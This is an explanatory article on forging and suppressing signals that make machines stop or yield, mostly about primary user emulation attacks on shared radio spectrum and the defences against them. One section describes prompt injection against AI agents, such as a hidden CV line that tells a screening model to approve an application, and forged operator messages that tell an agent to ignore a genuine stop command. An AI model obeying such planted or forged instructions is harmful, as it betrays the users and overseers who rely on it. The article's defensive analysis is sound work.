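# Spoofing the signals that make AI agents stand down or defer

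## What a deference signal is and how it can be attacked

A deference signal is anything that a machine is designed to treat as a reason to stop, yield or hand over control. The machine may be a lift door, a radio, a train or an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending email or editing files). Designers add these signals because the machine works among people and other systems that should take priority over it. But an adversary who can fake a signal, or block a real one, gains some control over the machine without breaking into it.

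Deference includes more than obeying an off switch. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a set of guidelines for automation that works alongside people, treats manual override as one part of a broader duty to follow people's directions and support their decisions. Its example of failure is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to take back control. The pilots' signal was genuine, and nobody had attacked the aircraft. An adversary can push a machine toward yielding too little, as this automation did, or too easily.

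Most of the signals that AI agents and robots obey fall into four kinds:

- Human presence. A lift door reopens when a hand breaks the light beam across it. The person doesn't have to send anything, because the sensor works out that someone is there.
- Opt-out flags. A "no junk mail" sticker on a letterbox is one. On the web, site owners post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers (programs that follow links and index what they find) should leave alone. The internet standard for that file, the RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, describes its rules as ones that crawlers are "requested to honor" and "not a form of access authorization", so the flag works only on crawlers that choose to respect it.
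- Stop commands. The red button at the foot of an escalator is the familiar case. A railway's emergency radio alarm is another (a later section tells of one in Taiwan).
- Authority claims. A caller says she is from the bank's fraud department, and the customer does as she asks. For an AI agent the equivalent is a message that claims to come from its operator or its developer.

Some of these signals can be authenticated, which means they come with proof, usually cryptographic, of who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way. A stop command or an authority claim can carry such proof, but a hand in a lift door can't. Authentication alone doesn't prevent replay, in which an adversary records a genuine message and sends it again when it no longer holds.

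### Forging and suppressing

Forging means producing a deference signal when the condition it stands for is absent. Suppressing means hiding, blocking or removing a genuine signal so that the machine does not act on it.

Both attacks try to cause errors that machines also make by accident. In a false alarm, the machine wrongly decides that the protected party is present or that someone ordered a stop. In a missed detection, it fails to notice a genuine signal. Noise and poor sensors cause many errors of both kinds, which makes attacks harder to spot. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015), a survey of attacks on shared radio channels, notes that malicious sensors can hide more easily because honest ones sometimes report false values too.

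A saboteur forges a deference signal to halt the machine. A competitor for a shared resource forges it to clear rivals out of the way, as a driver might use a fake ambulance siren to clear the road. Someone who wants the machine to carry on suppresses the signal, and this is often the machine's own operator, who loses time at every stop. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019), the US government's history of Wi-Fi-type equipment that must leave a channel when it detects radar, reports that some operators altered certified devices so that they no longer responded to radar. It concludes that some people will disable such a feature if they physically can, even when they know regulators will fine them.

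The motives don't correspond exactly to the two attacks. A saboteur who wants to harm the protected party will suppress the signal so that the machine doesn't stop or defer. Zhang and colleagues call it vandalism when a malicious sensor reports a busy channel as free, so that other devices interfere with the licensed user, and exploitation when the sensor reports a free channel as busy to keep the channel for itself. An attacker can also forge a claim of authority to suppress a genuine signal, for example by posing as an agent's operator and telling it to ignore a real stop command.

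### How sure the machine should be

A machine can rarely be certain that a signal is genuine, so it needs a rule for acting on doubt. The standard rule uses two costs. Let $D$ be the cost of a needless stop, $H$ the cost of failing to yield to a genuine signal, and $p$ the probability that the signal is genuine. Suppose that correct choices cost nothing. Deferring is a mistake only if the signal is false, so its expected cost is $(1-p)D$. Carrying on is a mistake only if the signal is genuine, so its expected cost is $pH$. Deferring is the cheaper choice when $pH > (1-p)D$, which rearranges to

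$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the machine should defer when the signal is more likely genuine than not. If failing to yield is 99 times worse than a needless stop, then $H = 99D$ and the threshold is $D/(100D)$, or 1 percent.

The same rule is used in medicine and, in a more general form, for epidemics. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$. Here $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one, so $H$ corresponds to $D$ above. In the more general form, used in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), correct choices can also carry losses, and the threshold falls towards zero as the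 loss from a missed action becomes far larger than the loss from a false alarm.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a well-known illustration of the 1 percent case. Someone hears a noise that may be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack loses 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. Running uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so the net loss from staying put is 9,900, or 99 times the loss from a needless run. An alarm set at this threshold will often be false. Nesse says that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms, but that holds only for noises right at the threshold, since clearer noises are more often lions. Engineers sometimes accept frequent false alarms on purpose. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* recommends alerting people at predicted shaking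 well below the level that does damage, because an alert set at the damage level would miss most damaging shaking.

The low threshold is a weakness against a forger, who, unlike an earthquake or a lion, can fake a signal to make the agent stop. The more an agent values yielding, the less convincing a forged signal has to be. If $H = D$, the agent stops only when it thinks the signal is more likely genuine than not. If $H = 99D$, it stops whenever it gives the signal more than a 1 percent chance of being genuine, so an agent that follows the rule correctly will stop for signals it considers almost certainly false.

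How much evidence does that take? Radio engineers use the rule in a form, given by Zhang and colleagues, that compares how likely an observation is if the licensed user is present with how likely it is if the user is absent. In the notation above, the machine should yield when that ratio exceeds

$$\frac{D}{H}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of presence before the machine has observed anything. Say that $\pi$ is one in a thousand. With equal costs, the observation must be 999 times likelier under presence than under absence. With $H = 99D$, about ten times likelier is enough.

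Learning how common forgeries are gives an agent only limited protection. If forgers send 98 of every 100 signals, each signal has a 2 percent chance of being genuine, and the agent should still stop for all of them. The needless stops do $98D$ of harm, while ignoring every signal would do $2H$, or $198D$. Ignoring signals becomes the better policy only once forgeries outnumber genuine signals by more than 99 to one. This calculation also understates the threat because it treats $D$ as fixed. An attacker can choose the moment, and a stop in the fast lane of a motorway does much more harm than an average stop.

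Nesse notes that as danger and noise become easier to tell apart, false alarms can fall without any loss of safety. Extra information can help with this, but against an adversary it works only if it is hard to fake.

A low threshold offers some protection against suppression. An adversary who casts doubt on a genuine signal has to push the probability that it is real below 1 percent before the agent will carry on. But if the adversary removes the signal altogether, the agent has only its prior expectation, which at one in a thousand is already below the threshold.

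### Spectrum sharing

Radio engineers have worked on this problem for about two decades because it arises in spectrum sharing. Regulators license many channels to particular users, who leave them idle much of the time, and spectrum sharing lets other devices borrow them. The licensed user is called the primary user, and a device that borrows the channel is a secondary user. The secondary user may use the channel only while the primary user is absent, and must stop transmitting or move to another channel when the primary user appears.

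In one shared US radio band, this duty is law. The rules, published as *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, provide for a network of sensors that listen for federal radio systems. Within five minutes of a detection, the system that coordinates the band must confirm that the affected devices have suspended operation or moved to another frequency. If the president orders the devices off the air, they must also stop transmitting as soon as technically possible. The band is already shared this way, and a 2026 notice from the FCC, the US communications regulator, *Additional Environmental Sensing Capability Sensors for the 3.5 GHz Band*, approved more sensors for it.

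Forging in this field is called primary user emulation, which means transmitting a signal that secondary users mistake for the primary user's. *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* (2013) describes the simplest case, in which two devices are using an idle channel, an attacker mimics the primary user on it, and both devices leave, which cuts the link between them. *Primary User Emulation Attacks* (2019) separates selfish attackers, who want the channel for themselves, from malicious ones, who want to deny it to everybody else, the same distinction as between the competitor and the saboteur above.

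A single radio often fails to detect a primary user, because distance and obstacles weaken the signal. Cooperative sensing therefore sends reports from several sensors to a fusion centre, which combines them to decide whether the primary user is present. Pooling reports exposes the decision to new attackers. A Byzantine sensor is controlled by an adversary and may report anything. In a Sybil attack, one adversary poses as many separate participants. The blinding fraction is the smallest share of Byzantine sensors at which the pooled reports carry no information. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, sorts attacks by whether they target what the sensors observe (as primary user emulation does), the sensors themselves, or the reports they send.

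Radio is a useful comparison for AI agents partly because people can measure the whole problem there. Both errors cause harm and occur at some rate, and some adversary has a motive to cause each one. The protected party in radio also does not help. Zhang and colleagues stress that primary and secondary systems generally exchange no messages and that sharing requires no significant change to the primary system. The usual defences, encryption and authentication, don't fit because they need sender and receiver to agree on something beforehand. A pedestrian in front of a delivery robot is in much the same position as a primary user. The comparison is weaker for an operator who sends an agent a stop command, since the two can agree on a secret in advance.

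### How an AI agent receives text

Agents built on language models receive orders and ordinary text through the same input, a problem radios don't have.

Such an agent works in turns. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist planted instructions, describes the usual setup. The model starts with a system prompt (standing instructions, normally from the developer), a list of tools and a request from the user. At each turn it either calls a tool, such as a web search or an email client, or writes its final answer. Each tool result joins the record, and the model sees the whole record before its next turn. Only the tool results come from outside the agent's trust boundary.

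Software then turns the record into a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that only markers in the sequence distinguish the system's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, and that nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an AI agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening model to approve the application.

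Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. They carried control commands and voices on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands down the line. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. Language models have no settled equivalent of this separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) takes a similar view and recommends that developers label untrusted text with its origin and keep the checks on tool use outside the model.

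The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in outside material, because some are legitimate. *RAISED* gives the example of a message that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. Developers can instead rank sources by trust. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes layers with system instructions at the top, the user's below them and text from tools at the bottom. The model still has to recognise instructions, and any data it acts on influences its behaviour. Deference signals fit this ranking badly, because an opt-out notice on a web page comes from a stranger and arrives in the bottom layer, yet the designers may well want the agent to respect it. A forged stop notice arrives in the same layer and can be the same sequence of tokens as a real one.

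## Detecting a licensed radio user, and imitating one

A forged radio signal, like a forged stop notice, can match a genuine one exactly. A receiver's options for dealing with forgery depend on how it detects a busy channel, and detection is hard even when every signal is genuine.

### Measuring the energy in a channel

The simplest method is energy detection. Chen (2008), in *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Cognitive Radio Networks*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the steps. The receiver filters out everything except the channel it wants to use. It squares what remains, so that positive and negative swings both count, and adds up the squares over a fixed time. Then it compares the result with a threshold. Over $N$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average power is

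$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^2$$

and the receiver treats the channel as busy if $T$ is above the threshold.

An idle channel still contains noise, much of it from the receiver's own circuits. If the average noise power is $\sigma^2$ and the received power of the primary user's signal is $P$, then $T$ should be near $\sigma^2$ on an idle channel and near $\sigma^2 + P$ on a busy one. But $T$ fluctuates around both values, and if the signal is weak the two ranges overlap. Raising the threshold then reduces false alarms, which occur when noise alone crosses it, but makes the receiver miss more weak primary users. Taking more samples reduces both kinds of error, because the fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

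*Securing Physical-Layer Communications for Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) cites IEEE 802.22, a standard for rural broadband over unused television channels, which requires a receiver to detect a primary user more than 90 percent of the time and raise false alarms less than 10 percent of the time. Suppose the noise power is 1 and the signal power is 0.1, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of −10 decibels. (Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.) If both are random and Gaussian, the receiver can meet these requirements with about 1,450 samples and a threshold of 1.048. A signal ten times weaker needs about 133,000 samples, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the SNR.

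### The SNR wall

On this arithmetic, a receiver that knows $\sigma^2$ exactly could detect any signal by listening for long enough. A real receiver has only an estimate, which measurement errors and changes in the surroundings make uncertain. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) showed that this uncertainty sets a minimum signal-to-noise ratio, called the SNR wall, below which a detector is unreliable however long it listens.

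For the energy detector the limit follows from a short argument. Let the true noise power lie anywhere between $\sigma^2/r$ and $r\sigma^2$, where $r$ is slightly above 1. With unlimited samples the receiver learns the total power perfectly, but it still has to work out where that power comes from. An idle channel with the noise at its highest has power $r\sigma^2$. A busy channel with the noise at its lowest has power $\sigma^2/r + P$. If the second figure is no larger than the first, the same reading can come from either channel. So the receiver needs

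$$\frac{P}{\sigma^2} > r - \frac{1}{r} = \frac{r^2-1}{r}$$

An uncertainty of 1 decibel means $r \approx 1.26$, which puts the wall at about 0.46, or −3.3 decibels. The −10 decibel signal in the example above is well below that, so no number of samples is enough to detect it. Cutting the uncertainty to 0.1 decibels lowers the wall to about −13.4 decibels, but the weaker signal in the example is still below it.

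Below the SNR wall, the designer can only choose which error the receiver makes. If failing to yield is the worse error, the threshold must be low enough to detect a weak signal when noise is low, so the receiver will vacate empty channels whenever noise is high.

### Recognising a signal by its features

Energy detection also can't distinguish a primary user from another secondary user. One remedy is to schedule quiet periods in which every secondary user stops transmitting, so that any remaining energy must come from the primary user. As Chen notes, this fails completely if a malicious secondary user transmits during the quiet periods.

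Feature-based detectors look for properties of the primary user's signal. A matched filter compares the received signal with a stored template, such as a known synchronisation code. Chen describes it as the best possible detector in steady Gaussian noise, and it needs fewer samples than an energy detector, but it depends heavily on the template's accuracy. A cyclostationary detector needs less advance knowledge. It searches for patterns that modulated signals repeat at regular intervals and steady noise does not. *Higher Order Cyclostationarity Detection for Spectrum Sensing* describes this repetition as present in almost every man-made signal. The method can separate types of signal and tolerates steady noise of unknown strength, but it requires heavy computation and long observation.

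### Primary user emulation

Chen, Park and Reed identified and named the primary user emulation attack in a 2008 paper. They attribute it to the flexibility of the radios that make spectrum sharing possible. Software controls what these radios transmit, so an owner can change the software to make the radio's signal resemble a television transmitter's.

Feature detection doesn't prevent someone from imitating a licensed user, because it identifies the type of signal but not the sender. A copied or recorded television signal has the same features as the original, and a matched filter responds to a perfect copy as it does to the original. The features can't be kept secret, because secondary users need to know them in order to yield.

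Suppose a forger transmits an exact copy of the primary user's signal for a fraction $q$ of the time that the channel is idle, and ignore errors due to noise. The receiver always observes the signal when the primary user is present, and observes it with probability $q$ when the user is absent, so the likelihood ratio from the previous section is $1/q$. Chen's simulations assume that television towers use each channel a fifth of the time. With that prior, if failing to yield and stopping needlessly are equally bad, the receiver should yield when the ratio is above 4, which means when the forger fills less than a quarter of the idle time. If failing to yield is 99 times worse than a needless stop, the ratio only has to exceed 4/99. Since $1/q$ is never below 1, the receiver should then yield every time it observes the signal, even if the forger never stops transmitting.

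Chen expects selfish attacks to come mostly from pairs of secondary users who want a link to themselves, so each attack takes about one channel, whereas a malicious attacker can disrupt several. Both kinds of attacker imitate the primary user on channels it has left idle, so the primary user, whom the rule protects, normally suffers no interference and may never learn of the attack. *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* notes that interference can occur if the attacker fails to notice that the primary user has returned.

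Emulation also differs from jamming, in which an attacker drowns out other people's transmissions. Zou and colleagues point out that a jammer doesn't need to resemble the primary user, and that unusually strong signals or high error rates at the receiver can reveal jamming. An emulator only has to trigger detectors that engineers have deliberately made sensitive, and its victims then leave the channel without being overpowered.

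### Effects on secondary users

Published estimates of the damage come mainly from simulation and mathematical analysis. Chen simulated 300 secondary users moving around a two-by-two-kilometre area with 20 television channels. Each simulation covered 24 hours, with between one and 30 attackers. Selfish attackers took bandwidth from legitimate users, and malicious ones drastically reduced the bandwidth those users could find.

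*Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* instead measures the probability that a network can't find even one channel for its control messages. This was close to zero without attacks. In one attack scenario it rose above 0.3 percent, and the network took nearly two milliseconds on average to recover. These low figures don't capture the service lost by ordinary secondary users, who can be cut off long before the network counts as down. The control channel fails last because it can displace them from any channel they hold.

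The most severe result is that an attacker that transmits only when the primary user is absent may, for some patterns of traffic, push the secondary users' throughput towards zero. This is plausible, since honest secondary users are silent while the primary user transmits, and the attacker can silence them for the rest of the time. Karimi, Taherpour and Cabric reported the result in 2020 in *Smart Traffic-Aware Primary User Emulation Attack*. They modelled the attacker and the primary user together as a linked Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. From this they derived formulas for the secondary network's detection rate, false alarms and throughput over a fading channel, and checked them by simulation. They also derived a statistical test for telling the attacker from the primary user.

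### Checking where the signal comes from

Any defence has to work without the primary user's help. *An Adaptive Primary User Emulation Attack Detection Mechanism for Cognitive Radio Networks* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces this constraint to the FCC. Defences also create a risk that secondary users will mistake the real primary user for an impostor and transmit over it.

Chen's defence relies on television towers having known locations and transmitting at hundreds of thousands of watts. The attacker in this model has a hand-held radio of a few watts at most. A signal that looks like television but comes from somewhere without a tower is probably a forgery. An attacker could pass the location check by standing beside a tower, but the signal would be far too weak to pass for the tower's.

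The location has to come from the signal alone. Chen proposes two tests, both of which use pairs of trusted receivers that know their own positions. The distance ratio test compares signal strengths. In the propagation model that Chen uses for tall towers, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so two identical receivers that measure strengths $R_1$ and $R_2$ can calculate the ratio of their distances to the transmitter:

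$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} = \sqrt[4]{\frac{R_2}{R_1}}$$

If the first receiver measures 16 times the power that the second does, it is half as far from the transmitter. The attacker's transmitting power and antenna cancel out of the ratio of the two measurements, so changing them doesn't help. The receivers then compare this ratio with the one they would expect for each known tower.

In simulation, adding receivers reduced the share of attackers who passed the test. The reduction was small when the tower was far outside the network, because a distant tower is about equally far from every receiver, which makes all the expected ratios close to one. Hills and buildings can make the test unreliable if they affect the two paths differently.

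In the distance difference test, both receivers record when the same pulse in the television signal arrives. The difference between those times, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the difference between the receivers' distances to the transmitter. The results depended less on where the tower and the attacker were, but the test needs expensive, precise clocks, since a timing error of one microsecond produces a distance error of 300 metres. Both tests assume that the attacker doesn't know where the receivers are, so Chen recommends keeping their positions secret.

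A third scheme of Chen's locates the transmitter by finding where a dense network of sensors measures the strongest signal. Individual readings vary a lot over short distances, so the scheme takes the median reading in each neighbourhood, which also limits the effect of false reports from a few sensors. With 10,000 sensors in the four square kilometres, the average error for a transmitter in the middle was 21.9 metres. That is a lot of sensors for the area, and errors in a real city could be larger because the simulated signals followed the type of propagation model the scheme assumes. A directional antenna increased the error, and the scheme usually mistook two transmitters less than 500 metres apart for one.

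All of this depends on the primary user having a known site. Ships' radars move, and so do licensed wireless microphones, which also use television channels. A microphone can be anywhere, and its signal is weak, with power similar to an attacker's, so both of Chen's checks fail. *Primary User Emulation Attacks* tracks a moving primary user with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from earlier ones and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than locating the transmitter from signal strength. But the method needs the primary user's starting position, and the paper lists measurement uncertainty and non-linear movement as unsolved problems.

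*Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* mentions another way to detect mobile attackers, which is to check whether radio signals correlate with sound. This suits wireless microphones, because a genuine one should transmit what somebody nearby is saying or playing, but it doesn't help with radar.

Regulators have also avoided the problem by using databases that list the channels a device may use. Dong and colleagues accept that such databases can eliminate emulation attacks. They object that registration imposes an obligation on primary users, who previously had none, and that a database of fixed sites doesn't cover moving stations.

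### Features that are hard to copy

Dong and colleagues identify the primary user by its transmitting power, without knowing its location. In the simplest version of their method, each receiver assumes the signal was sent at the primary user's full power and calculates its distance from the transmitter. If the sender is an attacker transmitting at lower power, every estimate is too large by the same factor, the square root of the ratio of the primary user's power to the attacker's, and the estimates are no longer consistent with a single transmitter location.

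Suppose the primary user transmits with 1,000 watts and the attacker with a tenth of a watt. The attacker's signal is 10,000 times weaker at the source, so every calculated distance is 100 times too large. Two receivers 100 and 300 metres from the attacker calculate 10 and 30 kilometres. The receivers can't be more than 400 metres apart, so no single transmitter could be 20 kilometres closer to one than to the other.

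Dong and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed the mechanism works. It also allows for primary users that move, such as radars. It fails if the receivers are all about equally far from the attacker, because the inflated distances still agree. It also can't detect an attacker that matches the primary user's transmitting power, either because the primary user's signal is weak or because the attacker can afford a powerful transmitter.

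Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the slight distortions that manufacturing flaws in its oscillator, amplifier and other parts cause in its signal. A receiver can learn these distortions from recordings of the genuine device. This could in principle identify a weak or mobile primary user, but Dong and colleagues caution that the necessary measurements are difficult at the scale of a spectrum-sharing network.

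Results against simple impostors are very good. *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024) tested its classifier against rogue devices that claimed the identity of legitimate ones. It measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random genuine transmission above a random rogue one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its classifier scored 0.992 indoors and 0.993 outdoors, compared with 0.939 and 0.918 for a conventional deep-learning classifier.

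Copying a radio's fingerprint is a stronger attack than claiming its identity. Simply replaying a recorded signal copies the fingerprint badly, because the attacker's radio adds its own flaws. But in *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) used different hardware to imitate chosen Bluetooth devices, without access to the receiver or classifier they were trying to fool. The imitations worked both over the air and when fed straight to the classifier, and they report success rates more than 80 percent better than those of earlier attacks. How much protection a fingerprint gives therefore depends on the attacker's skill. These were short-range consumer devices, so the result may not carry over directly to television towers or radars.

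Fingerprints can also fail without an attacker. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) found that models trained on raw signals mix up the device's flaws with its surroundings and with the pattern of the signal. When conditions changed, the models often misidentified one device as another specific device, and rejecting low-confidence answers didn't fully solve the problem. In spectrum sharing, such a mistake could lead a secondary user to dismiss a genuine primary user as a forger, the error the arrangement is meant to prevent.

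### Choosing channels against an opponent

Secondary users can also try to limit the damage without identifying the sender. *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* proposes keeping some channels in reserve so that services forced off one channel can move to another.

The choice of channel can be modeled as a game between the attacker and a secondary user. In the simplest case, ten channels are idle, the attacker can imitate the primary user on one of them at a time, and the secondary user has to pick one. If either side chooses predictably, the other can exploit it. The Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, is for both to choose uniformly at random, so the secondary user meets the attacker one time in ten.

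*Primary user emulation attack in dynamic spectrum access networks* (2012) analyses a more realistic game with many rounds, in which the secondary user updates its belief about whether the primary user is present. In simulation, the secondary user got a higher payoff with this updating than with other models, missed the primary user less often, and handled poor initial estimates better.

The game's solution depends on the payoffs the analyst assigns to each side. A selfish attacker fits the model well because it wants a channel and, according to *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks*, has to leave once secondary users detect it and move back in. A saboteur values the disruption itself and may not mind losing any particular channel. If it can imitate the primary user on all ten channels, choosing one at random doesn't help the secondary user, which has to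 stay silent or risk transmitting over a real licensed user.

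## Proving who sent a signal, and limiting what an unproved one can do

The secondary user is stuck in that last case because nothing in the signal shows who sent it. With authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver checks the tag. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag, so the check fails if they forge or alter a message.

How well this works depends on who holds the key. In the schemes that need the least computation, the receiver checks the tag with the same secret that made it, so anyone who can check a signal can also forge one. If an operator gives a thousand robots one shared key for the stop command, a thief who extracts the key from one robot can forge the command to all of them. Public-key signatures avoid this because the sender signs with a private key and receivers check with a public key that can't sign. Sen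 (2013), in *Security and Privacy Challenges in Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks*, notes that engineers long thought public-key methods too demanding for small sensors, until later studies showed they were feasible with the right choice of algorithm. Private keys can still leak. Sen describes attackers who get physical access to a network, copy its keys and use them in cloned devices.

Replay, in which an attacker resends a recorded signal, needs a separate defence, usually a counter or a timestamp, because the recording still carries a valid signature. With a counter, the receiver rejects any message numbered lower than one it has already accepted, but this fails if the receiver has missed the latest messages. Timestamps require the sender's and receiver's clocks to agree. The receiver can also send a random number for the sender to sign, but this only works if they can communicate in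 both directions.

None of this helps when an adversary blocks the signal. Sen lists remedies for jamming from radio engineering, such as hopping between frequencies in an order that only the sender and receiver know. Another approach is to let a device operate only while it receives a signal. Under the US rules for the 3.5 GHz band, published in the eCFR, phones and other end-user devices may operate only if they can receive and decode an authorisation signal from their base station. Blocking that signal stops the device, whereas blocking a stop command would let it carry on. This suits a protected party who fears interference, but it also gives a saboteur an easy way to halt the machine.

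### Helpers that vouch for the primary user

Secondary networks can't ask television stations to sign their broadcasts. In 2010 Chandrashekar and Lazos, in *A Primary User Authentication System for Mobile Cognitive Radio Networks*, proposed placing fixed radios, called "helpers", around the area where secondary users operate. A helper recognises the primary user from physical evidence and then broadcasts a signed list of busy channels.

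The physical evidence is a link signature. A radio signal reaches a receiver by several paths, some direct and some reflected, and each copy arrives with its own delay and strength. Together these form a pattern, the signature, that depends on the locations of both the transmitter and the receiver. Digital television includes known synchronisation sequences, so a helper can calculate the pattern by comparing what it received with what the station must have sent. It does this in an initial training period, then checks later transmissions against the stored pattern, which it keeps updating. Even a perfect copy of the television signal has the wrong pattern if it is sent from somewhere else. Citing earlier measurements, Chandrashekar and Lazos estimate that an attacker would have to be less than three metres from the genuine transmitter to match its pattern, and they expect physical security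 at the site to prevent anyone from getting that close.

Each helper records its findings as a string of bits, one per channel. The string 1001010000 means that genuine licensed users occupy channels 1, 4 and 6. The helper signs the string together with its position and a sequence number. A secondary user discards messages with bad signatures or old sequence numbers, and treats a channel as busy if any remaining message marks it busy.

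The sequence number stops replay as long as the secondary user can hear at least one genuine helper and so learn the current number. For a secondary user that can't hear any, Chandrashekar and Lazos add timestamps, which require more closely synchronized clocks.

In a subtler attack, the adversary relays helpers' messages from one part of the network to another as soon as they are sent. The messages are correctly signed and up to date, but they describe the wrong place. The defence uses the helpers' positions. If a helper's range is $r$, a radio can't directly hear two helpers more than $2r$ apart, so receiving messages from both reveals the relay. To work out which group of helpers is nearby, it counts the channels that each group reports as busy but the radio itself senses as idle, and rejects a group whose count is too high. In the paper's example, the limit is two, and the count is four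 for the distant group and zero for the local one. But an adversary who also imitates primary users near the radio can make what the radio senses match the relayed list. The radio then has to fall back on timing messages to find the closest helper.

This design allows low-power helpers and doesn't require retraining whenever a secondary user moves, unlike a design from the same year by Liu, Ning and Dai, which puts helpers beside the primary users' transmitters. The evidence for it is a security argument, not an experiment, and the argument's assumptions won't always hold. It assumes that primary users stay in one place, that no attacker is active during training, and that the adversary only wants idle channels to look busy, so it doesn't cover an adversary who wants to hide a primary user. It covers adversaries who impersonate helpers but not ones who steal a helper's key. Since one "busy"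 report is enough to close a channel, an adversary with a single stolen key could close every channel for the radios in that helper's range.

### A signed beacon

Wireless microphones are too weak and mobile for most of these methods. IEEE 802.22.1, a 2010 companion to the rural broadband standard, instead lets a microphone's operator set up a separate beacon, easier to detect than the microphone, which signals that the channel is in use. The beacon transmits its location, a digital signature and a certificate, so a receiver can reject a beacon from anyone without valid credentials.

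A radio that yields only to signed signals will interfere with every microphone that lacks a beacon. In the earlier example, ignoring every signal was worthwhile only once forgeries outnumbered genuine signals by more than 99 to one. If 95 of every 100 genuine users sign, the other five still need protection, so ignoring unsigned signals is worthwhile only once there are more than $5 \times 99 = 495$ forgeries for every 100 genuine users, or about five to one. Signing therefore lowers the threshold a great deal, but it removes the forger's leverage completely only when every genuine user signs.

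### Registries in place of sensing

With a registry, a device can decide whether to defer without having to detect another user's radio signal. In the television white-space system, a device finds its position, usually by GPS, and sends it to a database, which replies with the channels that are free there. In 2010 the FCC dropped its sensing requirement for devices that can do this.

The US 3.5 GHz band, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, needs sensors as well as a registry of fixed sites because its protected users include naval radars, whose movements the military doesn't want to publish. Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert*, a law firm's newsletter, cites an industry count of more than 440,000 devices deployed in the band as of May 2026.

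The sensors must detect signals from federal systems in the band and on adjacent frequencies accurately enough that the devices relying on them don't cause harmful interference. Under the eCFR rules as of June 2026, a non-governmental operator must run them, generally without relying on government agencies to announce when their radios are active. The sensors must not connect to military databases or keep information on federal systems' movements beyond what they need to work.

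The rules allow five minutes to clear a channel after a detection. In that time, a base station has 60 seconds to obey an instruction, and the end-user devices connected to it have 10. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, 2026) reports that a government test team has measured the whole response using real federal systems at Norfolk and San Diego. The presentation doesn't give the response times, so it supports the claim that the mechanism works but not any claim about its speed.

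The rules require secure communication from the sensors to the coordinating system and from there to the devices. They don't, and couldn't, require it between the radar and the sensor. An imitation radar signal that a sensor detected as real would therefore enter the system before any cryptography applies, and the system would send the devices an authenticated instruction to leave.

### When a sensor fails

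The coastline is divided into dynamic protection areas, which the system activates when a radar is present. If a sensor network can't tell whether a federal system is active, it must activate the area automatically. The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio* (2026) restates this rule and suspends it for a storm.

Hurricane Lowell was approaching Hawaii in September 2026, and Federated Wireless, which runs sensors there, expected power cuts. Under the normal rule, losing the sensors could have shut down about 500 devices serving thousands of customers, some of whom would need them for news of the storm or to restore water and electricity. The waiver let the company treat four protection areas as inactive while power or network failures cut off the sensors. It was to expire by September 18, and the company had to activate an area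 immediately if the FCC, the military or the federal spectrum agency told it to.

The order cites 18 earlier waivers since September 2022, and the FCC (2026) had granted one in January for Winter Storm Fern. Yielding when in doubt protects the radar from a suppression attack on the sensors, but anything that disables a sensor, whether a storm or sabotage, can then have the same effect as a forged radar signal. The waivers avoid that effect by accepting a greater risk of missed detection, with a telephone call or other official notice as the backup. They also show that the harm from a needless stop, $D$ in the earlier formula, can rise sharply just when sensors are most likely to fail.

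### From sensing to notification

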